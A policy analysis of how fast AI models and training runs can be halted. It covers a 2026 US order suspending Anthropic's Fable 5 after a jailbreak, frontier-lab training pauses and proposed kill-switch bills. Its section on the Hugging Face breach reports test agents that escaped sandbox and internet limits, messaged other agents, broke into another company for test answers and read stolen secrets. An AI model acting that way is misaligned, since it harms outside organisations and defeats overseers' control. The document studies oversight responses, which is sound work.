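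Economists have also asked how long a lockdown should last. Buelens's *Lockdown Policy Choices, Outcomes and the Value of Preparation Time* treats the problem as a possible conflict between protecting hospitals and promoting economic growth. Fernando Alvarez and colleagues calculated that, for an outbreak that begins with 1 percent of people infected, the best lockdown starts after two weeks, covers 60 percent of the population after a month and falls to 20 percent after three months. That schedule depends on the value they assign to a life and on how much the death rate rises as infections grow.

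The lockdowns also gained time for testing, masks and vaccines. *What a new pandemic model reveals about the effectiveness of lockdowns* describes testing and contact tracing as taking over once cases fall to a manageable level. In its simulations, small differences in a lockdown's strictness and length could determine whether the epidemic was suppressed quickly or lasted a long time, and half-hearted measures could do more economic damage than severe ones. The holding-time formula has a similar threshold, since a stop that is slightly too leaky can be almost as burdensome as a tight one and still fail.

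Each week that preparation takes off B shortens the necessary holding time by 1/(1 − r) weeks, which is one week for a perfect stop and slightly more for a leaky one. At April 2020 prices, a measure that safely shortened Britain's lockdown by one week would have saved up to about £10 billion in output. A reserve of trained intensive care nurses might have done this, but a reserve of empty exhibition halls would not have, because builders could turn a hall into wards in ten days.

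## Apply the checks to suspending an AI model: the US order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. Anthropic switched both off within hours of the order, and the one meant for the public returned 19 days later. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, call the order the government's first explicit limit on the release of a frontier model.

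Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, to defend their own software. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, which made Fable 5's safeguards very important. Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards.

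The times below are in Washington time and come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* and *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials about the jailbreak |
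| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

### About a day to decide

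Herrera and Nolan report that White House officials heard about the jailbreak on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios reports that Amazon shared its findings that night, and that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

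Neither account gives the hour of the first call. The decision delay was about 32 hours if the call came at 9 a.m. and about 23 hours if it came at 6 p.m. Both are much shorter than the three and a half days the FAA took after the second 737 MAX crash.

But officials were already worried about Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that they had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the organisation, a telecoms firm, without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

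If the danger was the spread of Mythos's abilities, the decision delay was at least two weeks. The final decision took only a day partly because officials had already discussed which legal tool to use. A planner shouldn't expect the same speed when the danger is unfamiliar and nobody has looked for a way to stop it.

### Under five hours to switch off

Anthropic took about four hours and forty minutes to carry out the written order. Officials had spoken to the company for hours early that Friday, trying to get it to withdraw Fable 5, and one told Axios that these efforts failed. The 90-minute deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with the models still available. Anthropic suspended them about nine hours after the 1 p.m. call.

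Anthropic argued with the informal demand but obeyed the formal order, which carried the threat of criminal and civil penalties. A company might not stop when asked, so officials who intend to try persuasion first should add the time spent on it to the decision delay.

The means of stopping the model already existed. Officials had to reach only one company, Anthropic, and they had its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the telephone. Anthropic ran the service and could refuse every user's requests without anyone else's cooperation, whereas in 2001 the FAA had depended on thousands of pilots to follow its instructions.

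### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" anywhere in the world access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Americans could still legally use both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everybody.

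The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, explains why a quick filter would not have worked. People sign up for an AI service with an email address and aren't asked their nationality. They can disguise their location with a commercial VPN, and blocking foreign locations would not stop a foreign engineer in San Francisco. An American could also pass the model's answers on to anyone.

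So the narrower stop first needed a system for checking users' passports or residence documents. Suppose 50 million people in the United States wanted to keep using Fable 5, and Anthropic could check half a million of them a day. Checking everyone would take 100 days, plus the time needed to set up the system. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider controls of this kind now.

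The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse that inspectors can visit. This is a good objection to sorting users by nationality, but it doesn't apply to shutting the service down completely, because every request had to pass through computers on which Anthropic could block it. Narrow stops generally need more preparation than broad ones because someone has to be able to tell who is covered.

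One way round this is to stop everyone and then add exceptions, as the FAA did on September 11 for medical and police flights. Commerce did something similar on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter that restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The letter also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so nobody had to check the nationality of individual users. This was manageable because Mythos 5 had few customers and Anthropic knew who they were. Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for, remained suspended.

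Officials may have wanted a complete shutdown from the start. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Amodei read the letter, realised the models would have to go offline, and phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the government chose a law about foreigners because it allowed an immediate order, even though it wanted to cut off everyone.

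### The letter and the law behind it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it now needs a licence to export a particular thing. The power to send one comes from the Export Administration Regulations. These rules rest on a 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act, and an office of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs the system.

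A federal agency must normally publish a proposal and consider the public's comments before making a new rule. An "is informed" letter imposes the licence requirement at once, without these steps (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that such letters also don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), no interagency review took place.

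Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the letters usually concern dealings with specific buyers and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he applied the order to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd and adds that he never explained which military intelligence uses the models served.

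The larger dispute is over whether using a model remotely counts as receiving an export. The regulations cover sending technology abroad and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States (a "deemed export"). But a Fable 5 user sends a request and gets an answer, while the weights stay where they are.

Several precedents suggest that this isn't an export. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and it said in 2016 that being able to access a technology doesn't in itself count as its release. The deemed export rule also excludes software in machine-readable form, although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

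The government could reply that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned about this practice, known as distillation. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, say, a cyberweapon. That would justify controlling those answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to catch them, which was the point in dispute.

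The law fits the weights much better, because a foreign employee who can copy them probably has received the technology. But an order limited to the weights would not have affected ordinary users' access, and it might have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from fixing the problem.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Fortune that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock seems closer to right about remote use, but the legal doubt did not affect how quickly the order worked.

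### A lawsuit that came too late

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its platform depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

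The company argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that a model and its answers may be "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects from control.

No court decided any of this. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Spencer Fane represented Legion, and its *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms that Legion dropped the case once access returned. Drilling companies in the Gulf of Mexico won an injunction fifteen days after the first of them sued. At that pace, Legion would have had a ruling on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 came back.

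A stop order with a weak legal basis can therefore last a few weeks, particularly if the company that receives it would rather negotiate than sue. A judge would probably have to uphold the order for the halt to last longer.

### What Anthropic built before the restart

Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter set no condition for restarting the models, so the two sides had to negotiate one while the models were already off.

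Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington on 14 June, but by 16 June the first talks had ended without agreement. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that no known method can provide such safeguards for any AI model. If the government had kept to that condition, the order would have had no foreseeable end.

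The government eventually accepted a much narrower condition. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks what users ask for and what the model produces, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead.

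That figure applies to one technique, so we can't use it to judge how well Fable 5 would resist another. The classifier also interrupts harmless work more often, especially routine coding and debugging. When dangerous requests are rare, wrongly blocked requests can far outnumber them. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous and a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would block about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

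Accounts of the government's testing differ. A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were good in general but wanted this particular gap closed.

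Lutnick's letter of 30 June also lists three promises by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic announced further commitments that day, including giving government testers early access to certain new models and providing staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

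The controls lasted 18 days, about 90 times as long as the switch-off had taken. Some of that time was spent arguing rather than building, and the repair was still much faster than the 737 MAX's, which took twenty months. Both sides wanted a fast result. Anthropic was losing the use of its best products, and Rozenshtein points out that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

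### Which danger did the order stop?

The government argued that a company with an exceptionally capable model had been told of a flaw in its safeguards and would not fix it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it, and that officials imposed the controls reluctantly. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports another motive, the suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

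Anthropic replied that it had told the government about the release beforehand and that the letter gave no details of the threat. A source close to the company told Axios that it had not refused to resolve the issue. The company's safeguards had been through thousands of hours of testing, some of it with the US government, and nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked the model's abilities broadly. Anthropic argued that no frontier developer could release anything if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

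Anthropic then tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

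If the danger was the kind of help described in the report, the order removed very little of it, because anyone could get the same help elsewhere, and r in the holding-time formula would have been close to 1. But officials may have feared that a small hole would lead someone to a larger one that gave access to Mythos's full abilities. Only these two models carried that danger, so switching them off ended it for as long as they stayed off. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos.

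The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the reported jailbreak was. There is much less public evidence on whether a worse one was close, and the government never disclosed its reasons for thinking one was. A short pause while both sides looked at the evidence might have been reasonable, because the service could be restored afterwards. The case for keeping Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks is weaker.

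Some critics suspected that a grudge was behind the order, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. Judges have disagreed about that earlier dispute. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports a ruling for the company in August, while Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes an appeals panel's split decision for the Pentagon. Neither article explains why Commerce acted in June.

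### The argument over the precedent

Critics worried mostly about how the government might use this power next. Ten days before the order, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government, and ruled out compulsory licensing. The R Street Institute argues that the letter created a compulsory system anyway, and that any future administration could use it against a company it disliked. The institute also expects other countries to rely less on American AI if Washington can cut them off without explanation.

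In Congress, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. In response to another member's question, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the executive order's voluntary path.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes rules for the next emergency. The government would publish its criteria in advance. Before suspending a widely used model, it would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", and congressional committees would receive it within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

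Publishing the criteria would probably shorten the decision delay, since officials and companies would argue about them beforehand, as the stock exchanges did over their circuit breakers. The 30-day limit would not have ended the June order sooner, but Anthropic would have known the latest date it could lapse. The required finding is a bigger problem, because if harm must already be broad and ongoing, the government has to wait for the damage that a stop order is supposed to prevent. Requiring a finding of serious and imminent risk instead would let the government act before that damage occurs.

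The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing test results with the government if those results can be used against them. Officials would then take longer to recognize a problem. They learned of this jailbreak because Amazon told them, and the next company to find one might hesitate to report a business partner.

Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. A government could use a high score as a trigger if someone other than the companies doing the scoring also checked it.

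### What the order left running

The June order shows that one company can stop serving a model in hours. Lutnick's order did not cover training. Anthropic kept its other models in service and kept the weights of both suspended models. The order did not bar the company's American staff from using the suspended models, but foreign employees lost access until 26 June, which may have slowed some research.

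Export law would be an awkward tool for halting a training run. It governs what people send abroad or release to foreigners, and an American company can train a model in the United States without doing either. The government could bar the company's foreign staff from the work, but that would disrupt the run and might not stop it. Shutdown bills followed in Congress, but in June officials could use only their existing powers.

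Anthropic also complied willingly once it had a formal order. It had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Spencer Fane reports that OpenAI likewise limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved customers after a government request. We can't learn from either case how long it would take to stop a developer that refused or pretended to comply.

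Pretending to comply would have been difficult in June, because any customer could check whether Fable 5 was off by trying to use it. Customers can't see whether a company is still training a model or using one internally. To check that, a government would need experts with access to the company's computers.

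## Check whether training runs could be halted in one company or one country

In the summer of 2026 two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused part of their own training without a government order. Each had found that AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had taken unauthorised actions on other organisations' computers during tests. The pauses showed that a willing company could stop a lot of training within about a day. But OpenAI took weeks to notice that it needed to stop anything, and much of both companies' work continued during the pauses.

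### How a developer stops a run

To stop a run cleanly, operators save a checkpoint and then end the program on every chip, as engineers already do for repairs. To keep it stopped, operators also have to turn off the software that automatically restarts failed runs and block new launches, because another team could start the same job from the same checkpoint.

Much of today's training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Many of these tasks involve running code, so the training needs isolated virtual computers, called sandboxes, as well as chips. A company can therefore also stop these runs by shutting down the sandboxes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July 2026 the company temporarily shut down the service that provided sandboxes for training. Reinforcement learning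 fell sharply while teams moved their work to a more restricted version of the service. This method is crude, but it doesn't require the company to find every dangerous run first.

A model's weights remain after its training run stops. OpenAI therefore also deactivated and encrypted the research model most involved in the incident and restricted researchers' access to it, according to the company's 28 July update (OpenAI, 2026).

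### The Hugging Face breach, from first sign to stop

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

The times below are in UTC. Most come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report. The start and end times of the activity at Hugging Face come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's own report.

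| Date in 2026 | Event | Time before OpenAI began to stop the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on a shared system | 68 days |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | 54 days |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the shared system fails | 14 days |
| 9 July, 02:28 | Activity involving Hugging Face begins | 10½ days |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain secrets from Hugging Face's internal systems | 8½ days |
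| 13 July, 14:14 | The activity ends after Hugging Face cuts network access | 6 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An OpenAI security tool raises an alert | 5½ hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests | – |

An OpenAI team had seen some of the messages and forbidden internet use in late May. If the first usable sign came on 26 May, OpenAI took 54 days to begin stopping the tests. The agents broke into Hugging Face after 46 days, so OpenAI acted more than a week too late to prevent the break-in. Once it had decided to stop the tests, stopping them took only hours.

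OpenAI had another chance on 5 July. The security team treated the failure as a security problem in one system, rebuilt that system and let the tests resume. The leaders handling the incident didn't know how significant the other team's observations in May were. Less than two days after the rebuilt system came online, agents were using the internet again. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response.

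Hugging Face cut the agents off about 58 hours after they first obtained its secrets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI did not connect its own tests with the intrusion until 20 July.

Even the last five and a half hours mattered, because two hours and forty minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a store on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had fully blocked new launches of the test by 20 July, but it had no tool that could find and halt every test of a given kind across the company, and it is building one now. The stop therefore partly failed the first check, because stopping everything quickly and reliably required a new tool.

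OpenAI also now uses automated monitors to check the reasoning that models write while they work, and it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that the FAA applied to grounding the 737 MAX.

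The monitoring uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent as much as the work it covers. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging but weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it had learned from this one.

### What the pauses left running

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and some work resumed as soon as teams moved it to more secure systems.

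Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. During that time it built a classifier to monitor the work and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. By 1 September most of the training had resumed, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says some high-risk tasks were still waiting for manual review or an updated classifier. In both companies, the length of the halt depended on how long it took to build the safeguards needed to restart.

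OpenAI has published figures on what happened to its computing power when one model was restricted. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. New security rules for Astra followed. In the next week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, but on other models it rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

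By these figures, the total fell by only about 2 percent. If danger grows in proportion to computing power and only Astra was dangerous, r in the holding-time formula, measured against the week before, was about 0.41. If the danger came from OpenAI's training as a whole, r was about 0.98 and the restriction gained almost no time. A halt meant to slow AI progress therefore has to cover the chips, or at least every advanced model a company could train on them.

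Even with the pause, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after finding the warning signs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company trained it on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far.

### Who inside a company would decide?

Frontier developers publish frameworks that describe what they will do as models become more dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for halting further development of a model at its "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. When Astra seemed to be approaching that level, OpenAI restricted work on it instead of stopping. This didn't clearly break the commitment, because OpenAI had said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. But it shows that a company can avoid a promised halt while the evidence is uncertain.

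Anthropic was slower to accept that a pause might be needed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training after the July incidents. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic had stopped only the riskier work, but outsiders could not predict from either company's framework when it would stop work or how much it would stop.

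At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends action to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. After the breach, OpenAI began writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which should shorten the next decision. But the leaders who would make the largest decisions have a lot to lose from a halt. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations around a trillion dollars (Fortune, 2026).

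Employees may press for a halt before their leaders do. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Keeping a model inside the company would only partly address the worry about release, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were being used internally.

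On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* describes their suggested measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. With such limits, companies would settle in advance most of the argument about when to halt, much as stock markets do with circuit breakers.

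Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The July breach supports Kaplan's concern. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during reinforcement learning, which a perplexity limit could easily have missed. Perplexity might still serve as one trigger among several.

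### Can a government stop training now?

Export law, which the US government used in June 2026, is poorly suited to stopping training within the United States. People often mention two other laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict economic dealings during a declared emergency that has a foreign source. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industrial production for national defence.

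The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the government could already make companies slow down with little preparation. A reader commenting on its blog disagreed, pointing out that neither the emergency powers act nor the production act mentions training runs. The Supreme Court had recently refused to read the emergency powers act as allowing peacetime tariffs, and the production act exists to make factories increase production, so using it to restrict data centres would be new. The reader seems right that an order would be open to challenge. But the Gulf drilling moratorium and the June order both showed that a legally doubtful order can still take effect and last for weeks.

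The same reader estimated that a new law would take four to six years to become enforceable, because Congress would have to pass it and an agency would then have to hire staff and write rules. Another reader replied that emergency laws can go from draft to signature within days. After the September 11 attacks, Congress passed its airport security law in 69 days, but putting the equipment in place took more than another year. A law that only lets an official order a halt doesn't need most of the work that follows passage.

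Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. But the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. This power therefore covers release much more clearly than training, and it probably couldn't stop a company from developing a model purely for its own use.

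### Two bills and a leaked draft

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two shutdown bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI revealed its part in the breach. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte, deals with emergency orders in its eighth section. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran wrote the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| Provision | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
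|---|---|---|
| Official who can issue an order | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary |
| What it can stop | Development, release or internal use | Running the model and users' access to it; training isn't mentioned |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | An incident that has already occurred |
| Developers covered | Those that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that sell access to a model costing over $100 million in computing and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
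| Length | 45 days at most, then renewable orders of 90 days | No limit given |
| Restart condition | The order must state one | None required |
| Challenge | Hearing at Commerce; courts mostly have to wait for a final order | Appeal to Homeland Security within 48 hours, or to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Shutdown equipment | Not required | Required |
| Checking that the company obeyed | No audit required | The department must check, for example by audit or inspection |
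| Largest civil penalty for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

Only the FRONTIER Act expressly covers training. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order a stop to "inference", which means running a model to produce outputs. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to produce outputs, so officials could argue that the order covers that kind of training too. But this argument wouldn't apply to the long initial stage of training, and the bill wouldn't cover a company with no commercial AI service.

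Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk is catastrophic only if there is a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as help with weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face breach fits two of these descriptions, but it is much less clear whether it was likely to cause enough damage.

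The AI Kill Switch Act sets a lower bar for harm, and requires none if a model resists shutdown, hides its actions from monitors or pursues unintended goals in certain ways. However, the incident must happen outside "structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test and then spread to another company's systems, so a developer could claim the exemption for an incident like it. Congress should probably rewrite the exemption, because the power is meant to cover, among other cases, incidents that spread beyond a test.

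Officials may also hear about an incident late. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report one, though OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach two days after the alert. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers to hire independent verifiers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The government would first have to license the verifiers, so this part of the bill is a response that must be built, but the emergency power would not have to wait for them.

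A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act needs only a preliminary judgment and takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The secretary must normally give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip that step if the danger is too close. A final order lasts 90 days, so the two together can last up to 135 days without renewal. Keeping a run stopped for as long as the 737 MAX was grounded would take six renewals.

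Neither bill gives the government a simple way to halt training across the country. Under the FRONTIER Act, each order must name a developer and the models it covers, and describe how the danger arises from them. Stopping five companies would require five justified orders, and the government might be unable to stop a company whose own models show no sign of danger. This protects companies from a blanket ban like the one Judge Feldman rejected in the Gulf, but it also lets competitors keep training while one company is stopped, including on a model that might cause the next emergency.

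The FRONTIER Act might also fail to cover the start of a run, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a new model wouldn't have reached that threshold yet. A run on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach it. Congress could close this gap by covering any run that a company plans to take past the threshold.

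Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite wording that overrode some state laws. A court can act quickly in an emergency, but the government would first have to gather persuasive evidence, and waiting for evidence caused much of the delay in the 737 MAX case.

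Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the kill switch bill this year (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Neither House bill has become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Anthropic's text is still a draft.

### Should a government have this power?

Officials may stop the wrong thing, as critics of the June 2026 order thought they had. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports a further concern that companies afraid of punishment might remove abilities that defenders use to find security flaws. An emergency order would then leave other companies' systems less secure even after officials withdrew it.

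Mistakenly halting a training run should usually do less harm than mistakenly taking a model away from its users. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost about $7 million a day, or $50 million a week, but a company can usually find other work for some of them. The run can resume from its checkpoint. The greater harm is the lead a company might lose to competitors at home or abroad, which is a reason to keep the first order short and to stop comparable companies together.

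A company with a large enough lead might also choose to pay the fine for breaking an order, since the FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day is only slightly more than the assumed cost of leaving the chips idle. Prison is a stronger deterrent, and the bill allows up to ten years for anyone who wilfully breaks an order. It also covers people outside the company who know about the order and help the company continue training, which might let officials reach whoever supplies the chips.

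A government could also use the power against companies it dislikes. Investors and executives who spoke to Axios for *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted fixed rules instead of case-by-case decisions about who gets access. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. Commerce must publish final orders and tell Congress about every order within three days, and it cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. The section would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to avoid these limits by giving another reason, as they did in June with a rule about military intelligence.

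The weak point is the first 45 days, when the secretary who issued the order would choose who hears the company's objections and no court could suspend the order except on constitutional grounds. Forty-five days is long enough to seriously damage a company that has done nothing wrong. Letting a judge review the order within, say, a week while it stayed in force would reduce this risk without delaying the stop.

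Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that the triggers, the targets and the choice of who gives the order "remain dangerously unclear". The FRONTIER Act's wording supports this objection. It defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. On that reading, the secretary could stop almost any model that might someday cause a disaster. A narrower reading might delay the order until the disaster had nearly begun. Published examples of what would and wouldn't justify an order would help, and officials could add to them after each incident. Companies can learn to stay just below very precise thresholds, however.

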